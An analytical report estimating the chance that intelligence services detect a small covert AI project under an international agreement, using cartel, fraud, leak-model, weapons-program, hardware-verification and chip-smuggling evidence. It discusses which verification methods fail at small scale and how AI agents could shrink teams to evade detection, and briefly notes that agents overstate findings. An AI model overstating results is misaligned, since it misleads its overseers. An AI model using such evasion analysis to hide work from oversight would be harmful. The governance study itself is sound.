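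Differences between cartels can also bias the estimates in either direction. Cartels that are easy to discover are over-represented among the exposed ones and tend to be short, which makes cartels in general look shorter-lived than they are. Unstable cartels often collapse before anyone notices them, which makes cartels in general look longer-lived. Harrington and Wei estimate that the average length of exposed cartels is at most 15% below or 10% above the average for all cartels. These errors are small, but their model draws all cartels from one smooth distribution and rules out a substantial group that hardly ever collapses and is hardly ever caught, which is the kind of group an analyst of secret AI projects would worry about.

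The recorded start dates are also unreliable. A cartel's official start is often the earliest date investigators have evidence for, or a date the defendants negotiated with them. Cartels therefore last longer than the records show, and the true detection rate is lower.

For cartels, a yearly detection chance of 13% to 17% is 34% to 43% over three years. The estimate from weapons programs was 33%. Although the two sources seem to agree, the cartel figure is an upper bound, and the weapons figure still leaves out every program that nobody found.

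### What two searches have in common

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they have not seen. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carries marks, they have probably marked about a quarter of the population.

If two services had searched for secret programs independently, the overlap between their lists could be used to estimate how many programs both missed. Suppose one service found 12 programs, another found 10, and six programs were on both lists. The first service found six of the second's ten, so it seems to find about 60% of what exists. If its 12 programs are 60% of the total, there were 20. The two lists together contain 16 different programs, which leaves four that both services missed.

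The result depends heavily on the two lists being independent. If the services had exchanged tips and eight programs were on both lists as a result, the same arithmetic would give a total of 15. The combined list would have 14 programs, so only one would seem to be missing. Programs that are unusually easy to find also increase the overlap, because both services find them. Both problems make the undetected share look too small. A program that neither service could have found does not affect the calculation at all.

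*A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011) applied capture-recapture to European cartels, using one authority's detections over many years instead of those of two separate searchers. Companies took the place of animals, and a company counted as marked once the European Commission caught it in a cartel. It could be caught again if it joined or continued in another cartel. The data covered 492 companies in 110 cases from 1984 to 2005, and 94 of the companies were repeat offenders.

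The model's two unknowns are p, the yearly chance that the Commission catches a company that is still catchable, and φ (phi), the chance that a company remains catchable from one year to the next. If both chances are constant, then for a company that the Commission caught in the first and third years but not in the second or fourth, the probability of the history after the first capture is φ(1 − p) × φp × (1 − φp). The first factor is the chance that the company stays catchable but escapes in the second year. The second is the chance that it stays catchable and is caught in the third, and the last is the chance that it either stops being catchable or escapes in the fourth. The best estimates of p and φ are the values that make all the recorded histories together most likely.

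Ormosi let p vary from year to year and found it below 20% in 16 of 21 years, with an average of about 10%. The yearly estimates are very noisy. The estimate for 1989 is 16%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 49%. The estimate is zero for seven years, but only because the Commission happened to catch no previous offender in those years. *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (Ormosi 2014), a later version that uses data on 588 companies up to 2009, also puts p below 20%.

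Both versions state that less than a fifth of cartels or their member companies are discovered. But p is a yearly chance, and a cartel usually runs for several years. A company with a 15% chance of being caught each year would have a 73% chance of being caught within eight years. The study is therefore better evidence about the yearly detection rate than about the share of cartels that are never detected.

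Its estimates are also upper bounds, since they describe only companies that the Commission had caught at least once. After being caught, a company had only a 29% chance of remaining catchable the following year, against 88% in later years. Some of the companies that dropped out had presumably stopped colluding, but others may have learned to hide better, and the model doesn't separate the two groups. García-Verdugo and colleagues relay two further criticisms from Park and colleagues. The method assumes that companies do not switch back and forth between colluding and competing, and averaging over several years blurs the effects of policy changes. Using a different method, Park and colleagues estimate a 9% to 23% chance of being caught and punished in the United States.

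### A collapse that exposed hidden fraud

Sometimes an outside event exposes one group of suspects to much closer examination. If that group was typical before the event, the secrets then found in it indicate how much the other suspects are still hiding. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses one such event, the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron.

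Arthur Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all of them had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and investors betting on falling share prices were also looking for similar frauds. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that came to light by the end of 2003 and had begun before the end of November 2001, too early for the companies to have changed their behaviour in response to the scandal.

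The calculation assumes that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's clients. If a fraction f of companies in each group were committing fraud, investigators exposed f of Andersen's clients and f × s of the other companies, where s is the share of fraud that is normally exposed. Dividing the second figure by the first gives s.

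The estimate of s was 29% for frauds that auditors exposed and 34% for corrections of published accounts. Dyck and colleagues consider these two measures the most reliable, because new auditors were well placed to find such problems. Combining them gives 33%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 45%. Two broader measures gave higher estimates: 47% for lawsuits over securities fraud and 52% for enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator.

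The evidence for equal fraud beforehand is fairly good. From 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients were no more likely than other companies to commit fraud, on eight measures. The comparison was also about even for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. If the scrutiny had merely brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, former clients should have had fewer frauds left to find in those years. This check is weaker for securities lawsuits, where the later ratio was 63% and the numbers were too small to distinguish it clearly from either 100% or the original 47%.

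The assumption of complete exposure is almost certainly false, and it biases the estimate upward. If scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud among Andersen's clients, the share normally exposed would be 0.8 × 33%, or about 26%. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their figure an upper bound. It could still be too low if nervous new auditors were quicker to label doubtful accounting as misconduct. All the cases are alleged frauds that never reached a final verdict, so some of the "hidden fraud" may reflect a stricter standard applied to Andersen's former clients.

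The numbers are also small, as auditors exposed only 21 frauds among the 2,757 companies. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the share of frauds detected at one quarter. Taken as a whole, the work seems to support a range of roughly a quarter to a half.

In a study of cartels, Davies and Ormosi similarly estimate that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones, so detected cartels account for at most a third of the harm. This doesn't directly give the share of cartels that are detected, since some do far more harm than others.

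### Applying the methods to states

The Arthur Andersen method is probably the most promising for covert state programs, because governments sometimes lose control of their secrets, as Iraq did after its defeat in 1991. Researchers could take countries whose archives or facilities opened suddenly, list every secret program found there, and check which ones foreign services had already identified. This would give the detected share directly. However, the opening has to be unrelated to the programs, so a country invaded on suspicion of building weapons would be a poor choice, as would one that chose which files to release. There may be too few suitable countries to give more than a rough figure.

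Capture-recapture would need the records of two services that did not cooperate, such as the American and Soviet services during the Cold War. Even those two were not fully independent, since the Soviet Union told the United States about South Africa's test site. Ormosi's version requires repeat offenders. Iran, where outsiders found one enrichment plant and later another, might qualify, but a few such countries would provide too little data to fit a model with dozens of parameters.

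The weapons estimate already uses the duration method. The method works better there in one respect, because historians usually know whether a foreign service found a program or the program's own government gave it up.

The numbers from cartels and fraud are harder to apply to secret AI projects than the methods are. Many countries let a cartel member escape some or all of the punishment if it confesses and supplies evidence. This leniency works partly because cartel members are rival companies, each of which can gain by betraying the others first. The staff of a secret AI project work for one organisation, and an informer in a state project might be charged with treason.

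Peru's experience suggests that the details of such an offer matter. According to Galano and García Oré, Peru began offering informers an exemption from fines in 1996 but received no applications while cartel members could still face criminal prosecution. It removed the criminal penalty in 2008, received its first application in 2012, and had received 27 by 2022. An AI agreement that protected informers from one penalty but not another might get just as little response.

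Cartels and frauds also have victims. Customers who pay too much and shareholders who lose money have a reason to complain, and they can point to prices or accounts as evidence. A covert AI project need not sell anything or harm anyone until it succeeds. The closest thing it has to a victim might be a rival laboratory that loses staff to it without knowing why.

Competition authorities and financial regulators can also search offices, demand documents and question employees under threat of punishment. A foreign intelligence service has none of these legal powers, although it can intercept messages and recruit agents in ways that a competition authority can't. It would also probably devote more effort to a suspected breach of an AI treaty than most authorities devote to a cartel. The lack of informers, victims and legal powers seems likely to outweigh these advantages, so detection shares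 from business crime are more likely to be too high than too low for a covert AI project in a hostile state. They may be about right for a cooperative state, where domestic regulators would do much of the searching.

However, formal powers matter less than they seem to. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined reported frauds in large American companies from 1996 to 2004 and found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger part in detecting them than the SEC, auditors and investors did. People were more likely to speak up if they had inside information or stood to receive a reward. Employees of a secret project have inside information, and an intelligence service can offer them money.

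### The effect on the weapons rate

The main count of dated weapons programs has 4 discoveries in 30 program-years across six programs. If services had found only half of all such programs, there would have been eight in total, and the count would be missing two. Those two would add 10 hidden years and no discoveries if each lasted 5 years, the average for the six. The rate would fall from 0.13 to 0.10 a year, and the three-year chance of detection from 33% to 26%.

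If services had found only a third of the programs, as with corporate fraud, there would have been twelve programs, six of them missing from the data. Together they would have run for 60 years, giving a detection rate of 0.07 per year and an 18% chance of detection within three years. Programs that escape detection may also last longer than those that don't. If the six missing ones lasted 10 years each, the three-year chance would fall to 12%.

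It is hard to believe that six unknown nuclear weapons programs ran for five or ten years each. For a base rate that describes only nuclear programs, the first of these corrections is already generous. The larger corrections make sense only when applying the rate to projects that leave less evidence, and they overlap with any later reduction for a small staff or modest hardware. An analyst who halves the rate for undetected cases, then cuts it again because small projects are easier to hide, may be counting part of the same difficulty twice.

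## Adjusting for team size and duration

Most of the weapons programs behind the base rate probably employed hundreds of people or more, while the example AI project employs 30. If services find small projects mainly through the people involved, a smaller staff should lower the detection rate. How far it falls depends on how often someone who knows a secret gives it away, and on whether that risk grows in proportion to the number of people who know.

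### A model of how secrets leak

The best-known attempt to put numbers on this question concerns conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that secrets such as a faked Moon landing would need too many people to survive for long. In the model, N people share a secret and intend to keep it, and a leak by any one of them, deliberate or accidental, exposes it. Each person has the same small chance, p, of leaking in a year. The chance that nobody leaks during the year is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the yearly rate of exposure is

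λ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The chance of exposure by time t is then 1 − exp(−λt), the same formula as for detection. When N × p is small, λ is almost exactly N × p.

The values of p come from three exposed secrets. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 1972, Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. In 1998, Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI.

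| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The calculation assumes that each secret had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. For PRISM, that means λ × 6 is at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so λ is at least 0.12 a year. Dividing by 30,000 people gives about 4 leaks per million people per year.

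At that rate, 30 people working for three years would have a 0.04% chance of exposure, or about 1 in 2,700. Using this figure in an estimate of detection would be a mistake, because it is the lowest plausible figure rather than the most likely one. Grimes deliberately chose the numbers that made secrets look easiest to keep, to argue that large conspiracies fail even then. With those numbers, a secret shared by 411,000 people, NASA's peak workforce, would still have a 95% chance of coming out within four years.

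The result depends heavily on the assumed leak rate. The FBI rate implies a 2% chance over three years. If one person in 1,000 leaked each year, the chance would be 8.5%, and at one in 100 it would be 54%. Nobody has measured the rate for a secret AI project, and these values span most of the range an analyst might reasonably consider.

### Problems with the three cases

The headcounts are the weakest numbers in the model. It uses the NSA's entire staff for PRISM and the Public Health Service's entire modern officer corps for Tuskegee. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that an institution's size is not even a rough guide to how many people know its secrets.

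The objection changes the result a lot. The figure of 500 for the FBI covers its whole forensic staff, because Whitehurst exposed problems across the department. The hair-analysis part of the scandal involved only 28 agents. If only that many people had known, the leak rate would be about 4 in 1,000, and the three-year chance for a team of 30 would rise from 2% to 31%. If 300 people knew about PRISM (an illustrative number), the chance based on that case would rise from 0.04% to 3.6%.

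Hagen also points out that three exposed secrets are a biased sample, since nobody can count the secrets that never came out. As with exposed cartels, this makes the estimated leak rate too high. Another error pushes the estimate down, and we don't know the size of either error.

A single leak is also not always enough to expose a secret project. Before Snowden, an AT&T technician named Mark Klein had alleged that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees had also come forward. Most people paid little attention until Snowden provided proof. Buxtun also tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee experiment before he succeeded.

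This last objection matters less for intelligence services than for the public. A foreign service that cared about American surveillance could have followed up Klein's story in 2006 regardless of how newspaper readers reacted, because it only had to convince its own analysts. Leaks useful to a service are therefore probably more common than leaks that cause a public scandal.

The model's mathematics also needed repair. Within days of publication, the journal's *Reader Comments* (2016) included complaints that the equations were flawed and that the values used in them were "completely unsupportable". One reader noted that the statistician David Cox had published models with changing probabilities in 1972. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, then replaced the formula for groups that grow or shrink. The original had multiplied the current rate by the whole time elapsed. For a shrinking group, this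 made the chance that a secret had already come out fall over time, which is impossible. The corrected formula adds up the rate over the life of the secret:

P = 1 − exp(−∫λ(t) dt)

The integral adds up all the small risks from the start until time t. The two formulas agree when the number of people is constant, so the figures for a steady team of 30 do not change.

### Public leaks and recruited sources

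The model leaves out discovery by outsiders, which is most of what an intelligence service does. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst acted on their own initiative, without offers of money or protection. A foreign service, however, can look for people with access, learn what troubles them and make such offers.

Mulligan thinks AI insiders may be unusually open to such an approach. The usual motives for spying are money, ideology, compromise (blackmail or similar pressure) and ego, but many people who work on AI are also conflicted about what they are building. Some would care little about whether the United States or China wins a race, and more about whether anyone can make the technology safe. If so, the leak rate in a project that its own staff consider dangerous could be well above the rate in any of the three public scandals.

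The Manhattan Project shows that the two rates can differ widely. The general public learned of it only after the bomb fell on Hiroshima. By then Soviet intelligence had spies inside the project, while Germany apparently had none. The staff were the same in each case, so their discretion cannot explain the difference. A service's effort and its appeal to potential recruits can matter as much as the number of people who know.

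Recruitment is much easier once a service has a suspect and knows whose employees to approach. Until then, the service depends on a volunteer or on already knowing someone who joins the project. A rate of one in 100 per year may be reasonable for a known suspect under heavy pressure, but it seems too high for a project that nobody suspects, because 30 people would produce a λ of 0.26 a year, twice the rate for much larger weapons programs.

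More informants would also mean more false alarms. Paid sources sometimes invent information, and Mulligan warns that language models make it easier to produce a consistent story with convincing documents. A service that receives ten reports of secret AI laboratories, most of them false, will need time to check each one, which leaves less time to respond.

### How the detection rate changes with staff

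To compare assumptions about team size, an analyst needs a detection rate for a project of known size. The six dated weapons programs gave a rate of 0.13 a year, but none has a known headcount. Suppose that this rate applies to a project with 300 staff, the most that South Africa's bomb program employed at once. The rate could then change with size in at least four ways.

The simplest assumption is that the detection rate is proportional to the number of staff, so a team of 30 has a tenth of the rate of a team of 300. Another is that the rate grows with the number of contacts between staff, since an outsider might overhear any conversation. A team of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 44,850 for 300 people and 435 for 30.

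Alternatively, the rate might level off as a project grows. In the table, the levelling version is λ = 0.27 × N/(N + 300), which equals 0.13 at 300 people and never exceeds 0.27. Finally, the rate might have a fixed minimum, because even a tiny team has suppliers, funders and families. That version sets the minimum at 0.05 a year, with the rest proportional to staff. The ceiling and the minimum are both guesses.

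The table gives the chance of detection within three years.

| Assumption | 10 people | 30 people | 300 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to staff | 1% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| Proportional to contacts between staff | 0.04% | 0.4% | 33% | Over 99.9% |
| Levels off | 3% | 7% | 33% | 52% |
| Fixed minimum plus staff | 15% | 16% | 33% | 93% |

All four estimates are the same at 300 people because the calculation sets them equal at that size. At 30 people, the highest is about forty times the lowest. An analyst can't determine which is right from a historical record made up of large programs.

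The contacts assumption is the least believable over the whole range. Most people in an organisation of 3,000 never meet each other, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of conversations. The assumption might be closer to the truth for very small teams, where everyone talks to everyone else, but a service needs contact between a team member and someone outside the team.

There are good reasons to expect some levelling off. In a large project, many employees know only their own task, and some may not realise they are part of anything secret. Hagen notes this when relaying a similar criticism by the philosopher M Dentith. In a team of 30 AI researchers, nearly everyone would understand the goal. A project with a tenth of the staff could therefore have more than a tenth as many people worth recruiting.

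The formula in Grimes also levels off, but only because it uses a yearly probability as if it were a rate, so λ cannot go above 1 however many people know. Even if a million people shared a secret, the formula would give at most a 63% chance of exposure in the first year. The effect is small for a team of 30. At a leak rate of one in 100, multiplying the rate by the headcount gives a 59% chance over three years, compared with 54% from the formula in Grimes.

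A fixed minimum seems likely, though its size is very uncertain. Someone has to sell the chips, rent out the building and pay the salaries, and a team of 30 needs hardly more of these people than a team of 10. The number of family members does grow with the team, so they belong partly in the proportional term. For the example project, a chance between 4% and 16% seems more reasonable than one near zero or the full 33%.

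The estimate also depends on the assumed size of a typical weapons program. If that were 1,000 staff instead of 300, the proportional assumption would give a 1.2% chance of detection for a 30-person project. With a fixed minimum, the chance would fall only from 16% to 15%.

### How the detection rate changes over time

A project's detection rate is unlikely to stay the same for three years. It may be high at the start, when the organisers are placing large orders and approaching recruits, some of whom will refuse. It may then fall as the work becomes routine, and rise again near the end if the team starts testing its results outside the laboratory or members become alarmed by what they have built.

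Staff turnover also increases the number of people who know a secret, even when the headcount is constant. In South Africa's bomb program, the total reached 1,000, more than three times the peak headcount. If the example project replaced ten of its 30 staff every year, 60 people would know about it by the end of the third year, and the average over the three years would be 45. If former staff were as likely to talk as current ones, the proportional estimate would rise from 4% to 6%.

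The usefulness of a warning depends partly on when the risk of detection is highest. Suppose a project has an 11% chance of detection over three years, and a government needs six months to respond. If the detection rate is constant, the chance of timely detection is 9.5%. If half of the total risk falls in the first six months, the chance is about 10%. If half falls in the last six months, it is 6%. An analyst who knows only the three-year total could therefore misjudge the chance of timely detection by nearly half.

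Shorter projects are harder to detect in time because a service has fewer months to find them and the response takes up a larger share of those months. If a response takes six months, a three-year project leaves 30 months for timely detection and a one-year project leaves six. Cutting the project's length by two thirds therefore cuts the useful search time by four fifths. For a team of 30, the chance of timely detection falls from 14% to 3% with the fixed minimum, and from 3% to less than 1% under the proportional assumption.

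A fast project might need a burst of hiring and spending that makes it more conspicuous, which would offset some of this. But the average detection rate would have to be five times as high to keep the chance of timely detection unchanged.

### Three small weapons efforts

The large programs in the base rate do not directly test these guesses. Three smaller efforts are closer in size to the example project, but none is a close match.

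South Korean scientists carried out secret uranium experiments for years, although their country had accepted international inspections. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), some 14 scientists at a state research institute took part in at least ten experiments related to laser enrichment between 1993 and 2000. South Korea said that only the institute's president had authorised the experiments. If all 14 scientists were involved throughout, the work took about 98 person-years, slightly more than the example project's 90.

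Inspectors asked to visit the institute's laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. They visited in March 2004 but could not take samples. In August 2004 South Korea disclosed the enrichment experiments in a declaration required by the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that had just come into force there. Its government said it had learned of them only that June. But the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pattern Seen in S. Korea* cited people familiar with the investigation who said that researchers had tried to block inspections and cover up the evidence.

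An older South Korean experiment stayed hidden for longer. In 1982, scientists separated a tiny amount of plutonium at a reactor in Seoul. Inspectors found two suspicious particles there in 1997 but treated the result with caution because the sampling technique was fairly new. When they raised the matter in 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004, 22 years after it took place. An AI project would not leave plutonium particles behind, so it could not be discovered even by this slow route.

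The South Korean case doesn't show that small teams hardly ever leak. In the IAEA's account, the laser work came out through the government's declaration, not through one of the 14 scientists. The chance that none of them would talk in seven years is 37% if each had a 1 in 100 chance of talking each year, and 91% if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, so their silence is compatible with either rate.

The experiments may also have attracted little attention because they were nearly harmless. They produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The IAEA (2004) board called the failure to report them a serious concern but noted that the quantities were not significant. Services had less reason to search for work on this scale than for a bomb program. An AI project might be dangerous even while physically small, if Byrnes is right about how little hardware is needed.

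The second case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that tried to make biological and chemical weapons. A small team within the large cult worked on the weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes, with help from ordinary members who often did not know what they were helping with. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. A 1995 staff statement for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put its worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000 and its assets at more than a billion dollars.

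The biological work began in 1990, stopped after police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, and resumed in 1992. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell and a substance falling from the air near one of the cult's buildings. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's attack on the Tokyo subway two years later. The biological weapons appear never to have worked.

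The cult had more success with the nerve gas sarin, which it finished making before the authorities reacted. Its leader ordered research on sarin in 1993. *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, records that followers released the gas in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. On 1 January 1995 a national newspaper reported sarin residue in the soil outside one of the cult's buildings, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. Unsigned documents, perhaps by a former member, had also circulated by then, but neither they nor the residue led to a raid in time.

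Discovery prompted Aum Shinrikyo's worst attack, which killed thirteen people. *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks (March 20, 1995)*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice, explains that press reports made the leaders fear a raid, and they attacked the subway to prevent it. The organisers of a secret AI project might also hurry if they learned they were under suspicion, leaving a government less time to respond than it had planned for.

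Foreign services did no better. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) found that no US enforcement or intelligence agency had considered the cult dangerous before the subway attack, even though it operated relatively openly and in several countries. The agencies apparently overlooked the cult because they were concentrating on weapons programs run by states.

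The third case is Project Coast, South Africa's chemical and biological weapons program, which began in 1981. It was the largest of the three, with well over 30 staff. American and British diplomats confronted the South African government about it in 1994, so their intelligence services had evidently found it by then, at most 13 years after it started. The public learned most of the details after police arrested the program's head, Wouter Basson, in 1997 and South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission held hearings in 1998.

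Pooling the three cases gives a rough estimate. South Korea's laser work adds seven years, with no discovery while it was under way. Aum Shinrikyo adds five years with no discovery, and Project Coast adds up to 13 years and one discovery by foreign services. The total is one discovery in 25 years, or 0.04 a year, which implies an 11% chance of discovery over three years. The 95% interval for that chance runs from less than 1% to 49%, which includes every figure for 30 people in the table above.

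Even the 11% is uncertain in ways the interval does not cover. South Korea and Aum Shinrikyo are well known because the authorities missed them, so the count probably leaves out small projects that services found early and stopped quietly. It also leaves out those that nobody ever found. The count fits the guess of 4% to 16% for a team of 30, but it would fit almost any other guess too.

### How far AI agents could shrink a team

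All of these calculations take the number of staff as given, but AI may reduce the number a project needs. By late 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A project that once needed 30 people might need only 10 if most of the 30 were programmers.

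Agents are less reliable at open-ended research. They sometimes overstate what they have found, and someone still has to choose the questions, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and decide whether a promising result is real. That judgment is probably the scarcest skill for a secret project trying to invent a new kind of AI. It therefore seems realistic to cut the staff to a few experienced researchers, but not to none, at least with the agents of 2026. Even a fully automated laboratory would need people to start it, pay for it and obtain its chips.

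How much replacing researchers with agents lowers the chance of detection depends on the same assumptions about size. Going from 30 people to ten cuts the three-year chance from 4% to 1% if the detection rate is proportional to staff, but only from 16% to 15% if there is a fixed minimum rate. In the second case, replacing researchers does little because the remaining risk comes mostly from suppliers and funders.

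A project's duration may matter more than its team size. If AI agents let the same team finish in one year instead of three, the chance of timely detection falls by about four fifths under either assumption. It is uncertain whether agents would save that much time, because faster coding does not shorten a training run or a wait for hardware.

Agents also need computing power. A project that replaced 20 people with them would have to run them on its own chips, leaving fewer for experiments, or buy access from an AI company. If it bought access, the company would have records of the work, and its employees might notice something.

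## Adjusting for the amount of computing hardware

Most of the weapons programs used to calculate the base rate needed reactors, enrichment plants or missile tests. The main physical evidence of an AI project is its chips, which use electricity, give off heat and leave sales records. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of chips.

### Power and cost at four sizes

An H100 draws 700 watts at full load, and the rest of the server adds roughly half that. Epoch AI puts a site's total power at about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment, mainly because of cooling, which brings the total to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The example project's servers would draw about 500 kilowatts, and the whole site would draw about 700 kilowatts.

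A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,000 each. The table applies these figures to four cluster sizes. The comparisons with ordinary facilities are approximate.

| H100-equivalents | Power with cooling | Cost of chips | Facility with similar demand |
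|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 MW | $3 million | Small supermarket |
| 500 | 0.7 MW | $16 million | Large office building |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | $310 million | Large university campus |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | $3.1 billion | Small aluminium smelter |

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives similar numbers for a real data center, with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, 237 megawatts of computing equipment and a capital cost of $9 billion. Adding cooling brings the power to about 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The capital cost is $45,000 per H100-equivalent, so a complete site costs about 50% more than its chips alone.

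Newer chips do more work per watt, so a given amount of computing will become harder to detect. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, with equipment that uses only 395 megawatts. At that efficiency, the example project would need less than 0.3 megawatts, including cooling.

Analysts recognise a large AI data center in satellite pictures by its cooling equipment, its rows of backup generators and its electrical substation. A site that draws 140 megawatts needs all of these, but one that draws 0.7 megawatts might need only a few ordinary cooling units and a single generator, which many office buildings also have.

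### Which methods work at which size

MIRI's draft rates how useful each method would be for checking on another country. A dash means the method has no rating at that size.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial pictures | Very | Very | Somewhat | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Very | Very | – | – | – |
| Chip sales records | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
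| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Human intelligence and interviews | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |

The example project's 500 H100-equivalents fall between the columns for 1,000 and 100. At that size, electricity monitoring no longer helps and satellite pictures help little, so an intelligence service would have to rely on sales records, inspections and human sources.

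These ratings are judgments, and some look too generous. The same draft rates sales records as only somewhat useful at 100 chips or fewer for governments rounding up chips on their own territory. A foreign government would usually see fewer records than the local one, so it is hard to see why the records would help it more.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It leaves out smaller ones because checking them could require more precise methods and intrude on modest clusters and even consumer hardware. It describes six layers of verification, each meant to verify compliance on its own. The technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.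 Satellite pictures, open sources and financial audits are only supplements, because a determined government could get around them.

The technical layers mostly monitor chips that inspectors have already located. Finding hidden clusters would require additions such as chips that refuse to run unapproved work, or random checks on who holds each chip from the factory until its destruction. Random checks are much better at finding large diversions than small ones. Suppose inspectors tried to locate 1,000 chips picked at random from the world's roughly 20 million. They would have a 99% chance of picking at least one missing chip if 100,000 had gone missing, but only about a 2% chance if 500 had.

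A small project also has far fewer potential whistleblowers. According to the same work, OpenAI's GPT-4 had 287 named contributors, Meta's Llama 3 had 529 and Google DeepMind's Gemini had 1,254, while the example project has a staff of 30. The work also points out that a rational violator will choose the kind of violation inspectors are least likely to detect. Better monitoring of known data centers therefore does little to expose a hidden one.

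### Chip smuggling as a test of hardware tracking

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them anyway. This smuggling is probably the best available evidence of how much AI hardware can escape official tracking.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and enough for 1,300 projects the size of the example. The estimate combines evidence on chips leaving legal supply chains with evidence on chips for sale in China. The two totals should agree, since nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages.

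For the supply side, Epoch AI added up the chips alleged in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the figure for claims that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, and raised it for smuggling that nobody had exposed. In a simplified version, if half of the alleged chips arrived and investigators expose a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 282,000 × 0.5 / 0.25, or 564,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gave a median of about 530,000.

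The total depends most on the share that investigators expose. In the simplified version, a share of 80% would lower the total to about 176,000, and a share of 10% would raise it to 1.4 million. Epoch AI considers both possible and says that the evidence is insufficient to determine the share.

On the sales side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added chips that buyers had obtained without a vendor. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

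Other estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, put smuggling in 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. As part of that work, it found 132 online listings that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but warned that these data were probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined.

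*Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for the same two years. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 individual chips, many of them more powerful than an H100. Feldgoise says that indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. He says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of smuggling remains hidden. If the known cases amount to 282,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be 564,000 if 50% is hidden and 2.8 million if 90% is hidden.

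The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because they share sources and methods. ChinaTalk's projection started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS method for its sales side. Epoch AI also based its assumption about exposure partly on studies that put the detection rate at 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. The fraud figure matches Dyck and colleagues' estimate from the collapse of Arthur Andersen. An analyst who has already used the fraud study should not treat the smuggling estimate as independent support for it.

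Taken at face value, the known cases amount to 43% of Epoch AI's central estimate. But two large cases account for about nine tenths of the known volume, and small schemes could be far more numerous and mostly undetected, so investigators may have found much less than 43% of all smuggling schemes. Press reports describe vendors filling orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one order of 2,000, which is four times what the example project needs.

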